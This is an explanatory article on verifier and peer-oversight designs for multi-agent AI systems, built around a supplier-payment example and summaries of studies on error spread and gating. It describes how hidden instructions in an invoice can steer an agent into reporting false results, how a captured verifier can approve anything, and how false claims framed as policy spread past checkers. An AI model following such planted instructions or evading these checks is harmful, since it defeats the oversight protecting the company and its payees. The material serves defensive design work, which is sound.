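# Central verifier or distributed oversight in multi-agent AI systems

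## The two structures and what has to be decided

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. A multi-agent system uses several agents for one task. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* describes such a system as several model instances that keep separate conversation contexts while program code coordinates them. Because the contexts are separate, an agent receives only what the code or the other agents pass to it. If one agent passes on a wrong figure, the next often cannot detect the error, so the designer has to decide who checks what before the system acts.

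The two basic options are a hub-and-verifier structure, in which work must pass through one trusted node that checks it, and distributed oversight, in which peers share the checking and no single node decides. In either case, a verifier is any model, ordinary program or person that judges the work of others before the system uses it.

### A supplier payment

For example, a company might receive an invoice for €12,400 and leave the payment to four worker agents. The invoice agent reads the document and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The order agent compares the amount with the purchase order and the delivery note. The supplier agent looks up the bank account in the company's register of suppliers. The payment agent turns these results into a payment instruction and submits it to a payment tool, which moves the money. A fifth agent, the orchestrator, may divide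 the task, hand out the parts and assemble the results, though a fixed script could do the same in a system this simple.

Under the hub-and-verifier structure, the payment agent sends its draft, the invoice, the purchase order and the register entry to one verifier. The payment tool rejects any instruction that lacks the verifier's approval.

Distributed oversight replaces the verifier with checks by the invoice, order and supplier agents. Each agent reviews the finished draft and either signs it or refuses, and the tool moves the money once two of the three have signed. The number of agents that must sign is called the quorum.

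The company can rarely recover the money after a transfer, so checking a transfer afterward is much less useful than checking it beforehand.

### Who can send messages to whom

A system's topology is the pattern of messages it permits between agents. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) use three topologies in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. In a star, workers communicate only through a central orchestrator. In a chain, agents run in a fixed order (invoice, order, supplier, payment), and each receives the previous agent's output. In a mesh, agents communicate directly with their peers, and none has authority over the whole system.

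*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares performance and error spread across several structures. It defines each structure by its set of edges, the pairs of nodes that can communicate. Here $a_i$ is a worker, $a_{orch}$ is an orchestrator, and $a_{agg}$ is an aggregator, a node that only collects results.

| Structure | Edge set | With four workers | What joins the results |
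|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $\{(a_i, a_{agg}) : \forall i\}$ | 4 links to the aggregator | The aggregator strings the outputs together and compares nothing |
| Centralised | $\{(a_{orch}, a_i) : \forall i\}$ | 4 links to the orchestrator | The orchestrator directs one or more rounds of work and combines the findings |
| Decentralised | $\{(a_i, a_j) : \forall i,j,\ i \neq j\}$ | 12 ordered pairs, or 6 two-way links | The workers debate in rounds until they reach consensus |
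| Hybrid | $C_{centralised} \cup C_{peer}$ | 4 links to the orchestrator plus some links between workers | The orchestrator, with some direct exchange between workers |

The first two rows both have four workers arranged around a centre, but the centre in the first row cannot catch errors because it never compares one output with another. The edge set alone therefore does not determine whether anyone checks the work. That also depends on what Kim and colleagues call the orchestration policy, which fixes how the centre combines outputs, whether it can override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds and when the work ends.

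In the payment example, a hybrid structure might let the order agent question the invoice agent directly about an odd amount while one verifier makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) notes that production systems often combine patterns, for instance by using an orchestrator for the overall workflow and, for one part that needs close collaboration, a shared store that every agent can read and write.

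Papers mostly call the hub structure "centralised" or "star", while Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, prefer "vertical or supervisor structure". All these labels imply a centre, but not necessarily a verifier. Kim and colleagues say their centralised design introduces hierarchical verification, whereas Hagag and colleagues define the star only by the orchestrator's control of communication. A finding about "centralised systems" can therefore concern checking, message routing or both, and one has to look up what the hub did in each case.

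### Coordinating, checking and stopping

Much of the confusion comes from treating three jobs as one. Coordinating the work means deciding who does what, and in which order. Checking it means comparing a result with evidence or criteria. The third job is stopping the work, which a person or a piece of software can do. One node may do all three jobs, but it doesn't have to.

An orchestrator does not have to be a verifier. In the orchestrator pattern that Anthropic describes, a lead agent plans, delegates and merges the results. If the supplier agent reports "account confirmed" and the orchestrator copies the phrase into the payment file, it has coordinated correctly without checking the claim. Anthropic describes verification as a separate pattern, in which a generator produces an output and a verifier either accepts it or returns it with feedback. The generator does not have to be an orchestrator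 either.

A system can also coordinate centrally while peers do the checking. Microsoft's *Use group chat orchestration* describes a design in which a central chat manager picks the next speaker, decides when to ask a human for input and ends the conversation. The participants do the reviewing in what Microsoft calls a maker-checker loop, where one agent proposes, another criticises, and the two repeat until the result is satisfactory. The manager can still limit the checking, since it can end the conversation before a critic has had a turn.

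Checking an action and stopping it are just as easy to separate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent system design, distinguishes verification, which produces evidence about a run, from governance, which determines what the system may or must do with that evidence. A check is a gate only if it can stop an action; otherwise it is advice. Hagag and colleagues warn that a gate can turn into advice without anyone intending it. If the agents that reason about safety are upstream of the agents with the power to act, the upstream judgments may become "advisory rather than binding".

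*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system that deliberately separates the three jobs. A coordinator routes tasks. A worker can propose that a task is complete, but only a verifier can admit the claim, and the verifier has read-only access, so it cannot rewrite the work it judges. The system refuses a claim if the evidence is weak, a check was skipped or an owner is missing, which engineers call failing closed. A second checker also examines completion claims, but its verdicts are only logged and do not affect the outcome.

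Wibowo and Polyzos apply similar reasoning to the coordinator. When an orchestrator routes the work at run time, the integrity of the whole system depends on that one agent's reasoning, so they would treat each routing decision as a proposal and have separate guardrails validate it.

The table below sets out five ways to arrange the payment system.

| Arrangement | Who coordinates | Who checks | What can stop the payment |
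|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone | Orchestrator | Nobody | Only the orchestrator's own refusal |
| Orchestrator with an advisory verifier | Orchestrator | Verifier | The orchestrator, which may ignore the verdict |
| Orchestrator with a verifier as gate | Orchestrator | Verifier | The verifier, by withholding approval |
| Managed group chat | Chat manager | Peers | Nothing, unless the payment tool requires the peers' approval |
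| Two-of-three quorum | A fixed script | Three peers | Any two peers, by refusing to sign |

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalises these distinctions by describing a system with three separate relations, using a 100-dollar expense claim as its example. The communication graph $G_C$ records who can deliver a message to whom. The authorisation hypergraph $G_A$ lists, for each protected action, the sets of signers whose joint approval suffices. The execution graph $G_E$ records who can request the action and whether the tool checks for valid approval before it acts. An agent may forward an approval without the right to issue one, and it may request a payment that the tool then rejects.

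From the second relation they derive a number, the authority cut:

$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

$\mathcal{Q}_x$ is the collection of signer sets that can authorise $x$. The authority cut is the size of the smallest such set, which is the least number of signers an adversary must control to obtain valid approval for a false claim. It is one for the single verifier and two for the two-of-three quorum.

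The quorum's apparent advantage depends on several assumptions. The signers must hold separate credentials that nobody can forge or share, and the honest ones must not sign unsupported false claims. The adversary must also have no control over the component that checks the signatures. If all three peers sign with keys from one server, an attacker who takes over that server can produce all three signatures. The number also covers only deliberate compromise, and the quorum gives no protection when honest agents all believe the same wrong thing.

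### Honest error, compromised agents and malicious users

That last caveat points to a distinction which the choice of structure depends on. A payment can go wrong in at least three ways.

The simplest case is an unintentional error, such as the invoice agent reading €12,400 as €124,000. Any checker that compares the figure with the purchase order can catch it.

A compromised agent is one that an adversary controls or steers. For example, the invoice might contain hidden instructions for any model reading it to treat a new bank account as confirmed. An agent that follows these instructions will report false results and may defend them when a peer objects.

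In Hagag and colleagues' threat model, a malicious user gives harmful instructions through the normal input and never touches the models or the code. Suppose a manager asks the system to pay a shell company that he owns and has already entered in the supplier register. The request is fraudulent, even though the amount matches the order, the account matches the register, and every agent does its job correctly.

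In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide adversaries more finely, by four starting positions. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as the doctored invoice. A user-level adversary works through an authorised interface, as the manager does. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure adversary controls something shared: the coordinator, the router, the common memory or the defences themselves. An attack can start in one position and end up controlling a node in another, as when the doctored invoice starts outside the system and ends with a compromised agent. For the hub-and-verifier structure, the infrastructure position is the worrying one because the verifier sits there.

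A structure can do well against one of these threats and badly against another. A single verifier with access to the purchase order will probably catch the misread amount, but an adversary who takes over that verifier can approve any payment that reaches it, even if every worker is honest. The quorum still works if one peer is compromised. But if the three peers run on the same model and rely on the same text extracted from the invoice, they may all accept the wrong amount, and their three signatures then provide little more information than one. This is a shared failure, in which several agents err together because they depend on the same model, prompt or evidence.

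Against the malicious manager, what each checker can see matters more than the number of checkers. Hagag and colleagues suggest that dividing a task fragments responsibility for safety, because an agent with a narrow instruction lacks the full context and cannot see later consequences. Three peers who each confirm a small fact would miss the fraud, and so would a central verifier that receives only the finished draft. A checker that also sees who made the request and who owns the other company involved has some chance of catching it.

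We therefore can't say which structure is safer without specifying the threat. Yang and colleagues point out that topology, coordination, the placement of authority and the arrangement of oversight are separate dimensions, but they often change together when a designer moves from one architecture to another. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, so they want researchers to report which of these dimensions varied with every security result.

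### What to compare, and at what cost

Three criteria matter most for the choice.

Error propagation is how far a mistake travels before something catches it, and how many other results it spoils on the way. If the order agent rejects the €124,000, the error has moved one step, but if nothing rejects it, the error reaches the bank. How far an error spreads depends largely on each checker's detection rate, which is the share of errors it catches among those that reach it.

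Auditability is the ability to establish afterwards what happened. It requires an audit trail, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what and on what information. The harder part is failure attribution, which means finding the agent and the step that caused a failure. A hub has an advantage because every message passes through it, but Yang and colleagues point out that wide visibility also concentrates sensitive information and control in the oversight layer.

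The security of the trusted node concerns what happens when that node is wrong, unavailable or controlled by an adversary. The hub structure makes sense only if the verifier is harder to fool or capture than the workers it judges. Distributed oversight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some component still has to count the signatures. In the payment example, the payment tool counts them, so an adversary who controls the tool can make payments without any signatures.

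These criteria have to be weighed against the costs, starting with tokens, the units of text by which providers usually bill model use. Every additional agent needs its own context, agents spend tokens on messages to each other, and each handover requires a summary. Kim and colleagues express the growth in model calls as $O(rnk) + O(r)$ for a centralised system and $O(dnk) + O(1)$ for a decentralised one, where $n$ is the number of workers, $k$ the maximum number of steps per worker, $r$ the number of orchestrator rounds and $d$ the number of debate rounds. These formulas give rates of growth, but as a rough illustration with all constants set to one, four workers with ten steps each and two rounds make 82 calls under an orchestrator and 81 in a debate. The number of rounds therefore affects the count far more than the choice of structure does. The number of calls is also an imperfect guide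 to the bill, since each agent in a debate carries a growing history that the model may have to reread.

Delay also increases with the number of rounds, because each round must end before the next can begin. A central verifier adds a queue whenever many payments arrive together, and if the verifier is a person, payments may have to wait over a weekend.

Finally, the two structures differ sharply in availability. Anthropic observes that when a coordinator or message router fails, everything halts, whereas agents that work through a shared store carry on if one of them stops. The same is true of a verifier that acts as a gate: when it is down, the company must either leave its suppliers unpaid or let payments through unchecked, and it should decide which before an outage. The two-of-three quorum keeps working with one peer missing, but the other two must then agree.

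## Estimating how far errors spread

Three numbers give a first estimate of how often a multi-agent system will produce a wrong result: the number of workers $n$, the probability $p$ that a worker makes an error in its part, and the hub's detection rate $d$. If one surviving error spoils the result, the result is right only when all $n$ parts are right, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$ if the workers err independently. Without checking, the probability of a wrong result is therefore

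$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A hub that catches a share $d$ of the errors, and has each of them corrected, cuts each worker's effective error rate to $p(1-d)$. The probability of a wrong result becomes

$$1-(1-p(1-d))^n$$

The payment system has four workers. If each errs in 10% of cases and no one checks their work, 34.4% of payments go wrong. A verifier that catches 75% of the errors reduces this to 9.6%. The table gives the share of wrong results for other detection rates, again with $p = 0.1$.

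| Detection rate | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no checking) | 34.4% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
| 75% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 9.6% |

Ten workers need a detection rate of 90% to do as well as four workers with 75%, so a verifier that was good enough for a small system may not be after the system grows. Because $p$ and $1-d$ appear in the formula only as a product, halving the workers' error rate helps as much as halving the share of errors the hub misses. The formula doesn't depend on who does the checking, so peers who together catch 75% of the errors would also get the company to 9.6%.

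Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives the same two formulas in a result labelled Theorem 4. Banu divides the probability of a wrong result by $p$ to get an amplification factor $A$, and bounds it with the rule that the probability of at least one of several events cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities:

$$A_{\text{independent}} \le n \qquad\qquad A_{\text{centralised}} \le n(1-d)$$

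For the payment system, the bounds are 4 and 1, and the exact factors are 3.44 and 0.96. The improvement from adding the hub approaches $1/(1-d)$ as errors become rare, which is a factor of 4 here. At an error rate of 10%, the improvement is a factor of 3.6. In Banu's own example, three agents each write part of a software change, again with $p = 0.1$, and a reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces the failure rate from 27.1% to 14.3%.

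The word "amplification" is a little misleading in this theorem, because its baseline is one agent doing one part. A single agent doing all four parts, with the same 10% error rate on each, would also fail 34.4% of the time. The factor of 3.44 comes from having four parts that can go wrong, regardless of how many agents do them.

Banu states three assumptions: workers err independently, any surviving error spoils the whole result, and the hub's detection rate is the same for every part. None of them holds exactly in practice. When workers share a failure, their errors are not independent, and comparing their outputs reveals nothing. A misspelled supplier name may do no harm, unlike a wrong account number. A verifier that has the purchase order will catch wrong amounts far more often than wrong bank accounts, so a single average $d$ can hide a part that nobody really checks.

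The formula also leaves out errors that the hub introduces. If the hub makes a correct result wrong with probability $q$, the probability of a wrong result rises to $1-(1-q)(1-p(1-d))^n$. With $q = 0.05$, that probability rises from 9.6% to 14.1%. The formula also omits false alarms, which waste time and money even when no wrong payment goes out.

### The comparison by Kim and colleagues

The formulas don't give the value of $d$ for a real hub or group of peers. Kim and colleagues studied the question experimentally, using 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a structure and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The six benchmarks covered web research (BrowseComp-Plus), financial analysis (Finance-Agent), crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), software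 repair (SWE-bench Verified) and command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench). They tested a single agent as well as the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid structures.

In the centralised structure, an orchestrator handed work to three sub-agents for up to five rounds and cross-checked their reasoning before combining it. The decentralised structure had three agents and three rounds of debate. The independent structure also had three agents, but its aggregator did not compare their outputs, so comparing it with the centralised structure is mostly a comparison of no checking with some checking. Only the comparison between the centralised and decentralised structures bears directly on who should do the checking.

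Kim and colleagues kept the tools and task prompts identical and matched the reasoning tokens, at a mean of 4,800 per trial. The matching may not be perfect, because their appendix caps a single agent at 10 iterations, while the limits for a centralised team add up to 45 (three sub-agents, three iterations each, five rounds). Whether the comparison is fair therefore depends on whether the runs kept to the token budget.

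The study's best-known numbers are its trace-level error amplification factors, shown here with the pooled success rates. The extra turns are exchanges of reasoning and response beyond a single agent's average of 7.2. The task-level ratios come from dividing the pooled failure rates.

| Structure | Pooled success | Task-level error ratio | Trace-level amplification | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
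| Single agent | 0.466 | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Independent | 0.370 | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 0.477 | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralised | 0.463 | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

### Why 17.2 is not a ratio of wrong answers

The figures in the fourth column, 17 for independent agents and four for a hub, can't be multiples of the number of wrong answers a single agent gives. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so a structure that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

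Kim and colleagues use two measures with similar names. The task-level factor is the multi-agent system's failure rate divided by the single-agent system's, $E_{MAS}/E_{SAS}$. The trace-level factor is meant to capture the extra computation that coordination failures cause, and they estimate it from the tokens in execution traces, the logs of what the agents did. The 17.2 and 4.4 figures are trace-level factors.

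Even as a measure of wasted work, the factor of 17.2 is hard to interpret. The independent agents send each other no messages, and their coordination failure rate is zero in the same study's error classification, yet they have the highest factor by far. I would take the order of the factors as weak evidence that checking contains errors, and would not use their sizes for anything.

Banu mixes up the two measures when comparing Theorem 4 with the figures 17.2 and 4.4. Banu describes these figures as values of $E_{MAS}/E_{SAS}$, the task-level definition in the revised study, but cites 180 configurations instead of 260, so the comparison probably rests on an earlier version. Banu does warn against using the figures to estimate $n$ or $d$. The theorem supports this warning because it allows an amplification of at most 3 for three agents, and Kim and colleagues used three independent agents.

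The task-level ratios are much smaller. Kim and colleagues put them at about 1.1 to 1.3, but of the ratios computed from their pooled success rates, only the independent structure's 1.18 falls in that range. The other structures are all within 3% of the single agent, and the decentralised one does slightly better than it. Computing a ratio for each benchmark and then averaging gives about 1.06 for the centralised structure and 1.02 for the decentralised one, both still below that range.

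Kim and colleagues present the pooled rates as covering all six benchmarks, but the 0.466 for the single agent and the 0.463 for the centralised structure match the averages of only four, without SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Including those two gives plain averages of about 0.455 and 0.439 and raises the centralised ratio from 1.01 to 1.03. This doesn't change the conclusion, but it is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

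Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts success from the model's capability, the properties of the task and the coordination measures. Error amplification had no significant main effect (coefficient 0.014, $p = 0.658$), and they think that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between structures better. In one interaction, high amplification went with worse results on tasks that a single agent already did well ($p = 0.022$), but this was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The regression is a weak test of amplification's effect because they used a single amplification value for each structure across all benchmarks. That gives only five distinct values, and the five structures also differ in many other ways.

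### Which errors and tasks favoured which structure

Kim and colleagues' breakdown of how often each of four types of error occurred is more useful for a designer. A logical contradiction is an output that conflicts with itself or its premises. Numerical drift is a calculation error of more than 5%, and a context omission is a failure to use something established earlier. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or clashing assignments, arise only with several agents.

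| Error type | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The hub had its clearest advantage in context omissions, which makes sense if the orchestrator is the only agent that sees all the findings. Kim and colleagues report a 66.8% reduction, measured from the top of the baseline range, but from the bottom it is about 47%. Hub and peers did equally well on numerical drift, so a company that mostly worries about misread amounts would have no reason in these data to prefer one over the other. The hybrid structure had more numerical drift than the baseline (26.4%) and a coordination failure rate of 12.4%.

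Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% across the three structures with some form of checking, and by 31.4% on the financial tasks, where structured numbers are easier to verify. But the overall success rate barely changed. Catching factual errors evidently does not help when a task fails for another reason, such as a plan that uses up its budget on messages.

The results by benchmark differ far more than the pooled ones:

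| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| WorkBench | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.347 |
| PlanCraft | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.332 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.344 | 0.278 | 0.322 |

Both structures greatly helped with financial analysis, where one agent could read the news, another could read company filings and a third could assess operations. Both greatly hurt performance on PlanCraft. A single agent could craft a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The centralised structure's failure rate ranged from 0.57 times the single agent's on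 Finance-Agent to 1.66 times on PlanCraft. The choice between hub and peers did not make as large a difference on any benchmark.

Where the hub and peers differed, the hub was slightly ahead on Finance-Agent and SWE-bench Verified, and the peers on the other four. The differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench mean little, because each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks and the confidence intervals are typically about 20 percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 0.48 with either a hub or peers, Gemini 3.0 Pro did better with peers (0.50 against 0.44), and Gemini 3.0 Flash did better with a hub (0.48 against 0.40). Their regression had predicted that the hybrid would do best for all three models, but it didn't do best for any of them.

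They consider this their most robust finding: extra agents help little once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so a single agent will now exceed that threshold on more tasks, if the threshold still applies to these models.

An experiment with mixed teams bears on the product $p(1-d)$. On BrowseComp-Plus, a strong orchestrator with weak workers did worse than a weak orchestrator with strong workers in all three model families. The success rates were 0.19 versus 0.21 with GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, and 0.37 versus 0.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7. The differences are small and come from one benchmark of 100 tasks, but they are a reason to hesitate before spending the whole budget on the hub.

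### How an error travels over several rounds

The detection-rate formula describes a single pass in which workers deliver their output and the hub checks it. In many systems, though, the agents read each other's outputs for several rounds, so an error that starts with one agent can reach all of them. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread the way epidemiologists model an infection.

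They follow one false claim through the system. An agent has adopted the claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it does not count. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$, and $N(i)$ the set of agents whose output it reads. In each round, every agent in $N(i)$ that has adopted the claim gets one chance to pass it on and succeeds with probability $\beta$. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it again with probability $\delta$, through self-correction, outside evidence or forgetting. Together this gives

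$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + (1-s_i(t))\Big[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}(1-\beta s_j(t))\Big]$$

The bracket is the probability that at least one neighbour persuades the agent. With $\beta = 0.3$, an agent adopts the claim 30% of the time when it hears it from one neighbour and 66% of the time when it hears it from three. The model treats three repetitions as three separate chances to be persuaded, even if they all come from the same mistake. The coverage $S(t)$ is the average of $s_i(t)$ over all agents. The system has reached a false consensus when the coverage stays above a chosen level for several rounds.

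While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and the claim grows by a factor of about $(1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A)$ per round. It therefore spreads if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, measures how strongly the links amplify a small disturbance from round to round. For $n$ agents with two-way links, $\rho(A)$ is $\sqrt{n-1}$ in a star and $n-1$ in a complete mesh, or about 2.24 and 5 for six agents.

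Suppose that in each round an agent drops a false claim with probability 0.5 ($\delta$) and passes it to each neighbor with probability 0.15 ($\beta$). In the six-node star, $\beta\rho(A)$ is about 0.34, which is below $\delta$, so the claim dies out. In the mesh it is 0.75, and the number of agents holding the claim grows by about a quarter each round at first. In this model, agents can be more careless in a star than in a mesh before a false claim spreads.

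The first weakness of this comparison is that $\beta$ varies with topology. Xie and colleagues fitted it to systems of five agents and got 0.67 for a star and 0.37 for a mesh, with $\delta$ almost zero in both. Multiplying these values by the spectral radii, 2 for the star and 4 for the mesh, gives 1.34 and 1.48, so the star's advantage nearly disappears and both are far above the threshold.

The threshold also fails for one-way chains. If each agent only passes its work forward, all eigenvalues of $A$ are zero, and the criterion predicts that no error will spread. Yet the five-agent chain reached 92% coverage. The criterion describes growth over many rounds of mutual exposure, whereas an error in a chain moves along to the end. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

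### Measured spread in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted an error in six common software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they put it in the system instructions of the agent that first receives the work.

| Framework | Topology | Final share of agents that adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
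| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

The error spread at different speeds in different topologies, but the outcome was nearly the same. In the chains it spread one agent at a time, in the stars it reached every agent once the hub had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached every agent within three steps. Some of the systems had an agent assigned as a reviewer or quality checker, but this did not reliably stop the error. Among the hubs, LangGraph's supervisor chose which worker acted next and maintained the shared state, and CrewAI's manager gave directives and collected the results. Neither was a verifier in the strict sense, because nothing required it to test a claim against evidence before passing it on.

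Xie and colleagues also varied where the error started in the two star frameworks. An error planted in the hub had an infection rate of 100% in both, while one planted in a worker had a rate of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. This is probably the study's best evidence for a central structure, because a worker's error has to get through the hub to reach other agents and seldom does. However, the hub's own errors reach the workers unchecked, and an adversary who steers the hub would benefit from this. If all four agents were equally likely to start an error, the average infection rate would be about 37% in CrewAI and 32% in LangGraph. It would be lower if the hub erred less often than its workers.

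The 100% figures may overstate how far honest errors spread, because agents tend to treat their system instructions as authoritative, while an honest error usually arrives as an ordinary message from another agent. In a separate attack experiment, Xie and colleagues sent a bare false claim as a message, and it reached the final product close to 0% of the time in almost all settings. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 46.7%. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, the rate rose to between 77% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it stayed between 32% and 52%. So the wording of an error mattered at least as much as the topology, and two frameworks both classed as stars behaved very differently.

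Xie and colleagues also measured how many rounds of polluted work, which somebody has to find and redo, had built up before a correction. The average was 1.0 rounds for corrections at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They describe this increase as the system's growing resistance to correction, but the measure does not show that late corrections fail more often.

### What their mitigation achieved

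To contain the spread, Xie and colleagues added a software layer that intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets confirmed claims through and returns contradicted ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. The operator chooses one of three modes for claims that the record neither confirms nor contradicts. Speed mode forwards them with a warning label, Balanced mode verifies those from influential agents such as aggregators, and Strict mode verifies all of them.

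The layer doesn't change how the agents are linked, but every message must now pass one trusted checker. Oversight therefore has a hub-and-verifier structure, whatever the topology.

Xie and colleagues tested it on one framework per topology (MetaGPT, LangGraph and AutoGen) and compared it with self-reflection, where each agent reviews its own message before sending it.

| Method | Runs without infection in the final product | Usable and uninfected | Tokens per such run | Seconds per such run |
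|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Strict mode uses almost three times as many tokens as Speed mode but avoids infection in only five more runs per hundred. All three modes did worse than their averages on LangGraph when the false claim was presented as a security fix, keeping only 76.7% of runs free of infection. The layer checked claims against a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built themselves, so a company with less complete records should expect weaker protection.

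They also removed parts of the layer in turn, under the Strict mode. Without the step that blocks or returns a bad claim, the system still ran its checks and used about 35,000 tokens, but only 3.1% of runs avoided infection, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. This is strong evidence for a gate over an advisory check, though it comes from a single study.

If a gate on every link detects a share $d$ of the false claims that pass through it, $\beta$ falls to $\beta(1-d)$, and an error spreads only if $\beta(1-d)\rho(A) > \delta$. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the gate must catch about 66% of the false claims to stop the spread in a six-node star and 85% in a six-node mesh. In the fits by Xie and colleagues, the Speed mode lowered $\beta$ from 0.42 to 0.07 in LangGraph and from 0.26 to 0.05 in AutoGen, as if it had blocked a little over 80% of the transmissions. Final coverage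 fell from 0.80 to 0.18 in LangGraph and from 0.76 to 0.17 in AutoGen. The fitted $\delta$ also dropped to zero, so by the formula both systems are still slightly above the threshold. When so little spreads, the data probably can't separate the two parameters well.

### Measuring spread with planted errors

Neither the topology nor published averages are enough to determine how far errors will spread in a particular system, so a company has to measure its own. The procedure Xie and colleagues used to calibrate their model is a good template. It starts with a meaningless marker, so that nobody can mistake it for an error the agents made on their own.

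For each trial they generated a new random codeword in a fixed format, gave it to one agent and searched every later output for it. Before searching, they normalised the text by unifying character codes and line endings, removing invisible characters and stripping a surrounding pair of quotation marks. After that only an exact match counted. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each topology. With $R$ trials and $N$ agents, and $X_{i,r}(t)$ equal to 1 if agent $i$ has the codeword at round $t$ of trial $r$, the measured coverage is

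$$S_{obs}(t) = \frac{1}{RN}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_{i,r}(t)$$

A codeword shows which agents copy from which, and often reveals links missing from the design documents, such as a shared memory that all the agents read. But a verifier has no grounds for rejecting a meaningless string, so a codeword can't be used to measure the detection rate. To measure that, the company needs false claims that are checkable and harmless.

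A tester could set up a copy of the payment system with a dummy payment tool, then change the amount in the invoice agent's output from €12,400 to €12,940, or change one digit of the bank account number. The tester then records which agents rely on the false figure, which reject it, and whether the dummy tool receives it. A text search for the figure can miss agents that rely on it, because an agent may write "the amount matches the order" without repeating it. In doubtful cases, the tester can rerun the step with the correct figure and see whether the conclusion changes.

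The planted errors should also start at different agents. Xie and colleagues distinguish the entry agent, the hub and an ordinary worker, and in their star frameworks the difference between hub and worker was the largest effect. In the payment system, this means planting some errors in the invoice agent's output, some in the supplier agent's, and some in the orchestrator's own summary. Errors from past incidents are better to plant than invented ones, which tend to be more obvious.

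The detection rate is then the number of planted errors the verifier caught, divided by the number that reached it. An error that an earlier agent corrected never reached the verifier, so it doesn't belong in the denominator. Small samples give very rough estimates. If the verifier catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. With four workers and $p = 0.1$, 17.5% of payments would be wrong at the low end of that interval and 4.4% at the high end. Catching 150 of 200 narrows the interval to between 69% and 80%. Because a verifier that rejects every payment has a perfect detection rate, the tester should also send correct payments through and count how many are rejected.

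To estimate $\beta$ and $\delta$, Xie and colleagues tried all pairs of values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05, kept the pair whose predicted curve had the smallest mean squared difference from the measured one, and then searched around it in steps of 0.01. Many companies can skip this and directly compare the coverage curves with the gate on and off, keeping everything else the same. After the trials, the tester has to clear the planted figures from any shared memory or supplier record the agents can read, or the agents may use one in the next real payment.

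## Making peer checks reliable

Peers can check each other's work in at least four ways. They can review a draft independently, vote on it, debate it, or agree on each entry before it goes into a shared record. The table shows how each method would work for the supplier payment, provided the payment tool enforces the result.

| Form | What each peer sees | Who can block the payment | How a dispute ends |
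|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | The draft and its evidence, but no other review | Any reviewer whose signature the tool requires | The draft goes back for correction, or to a person |
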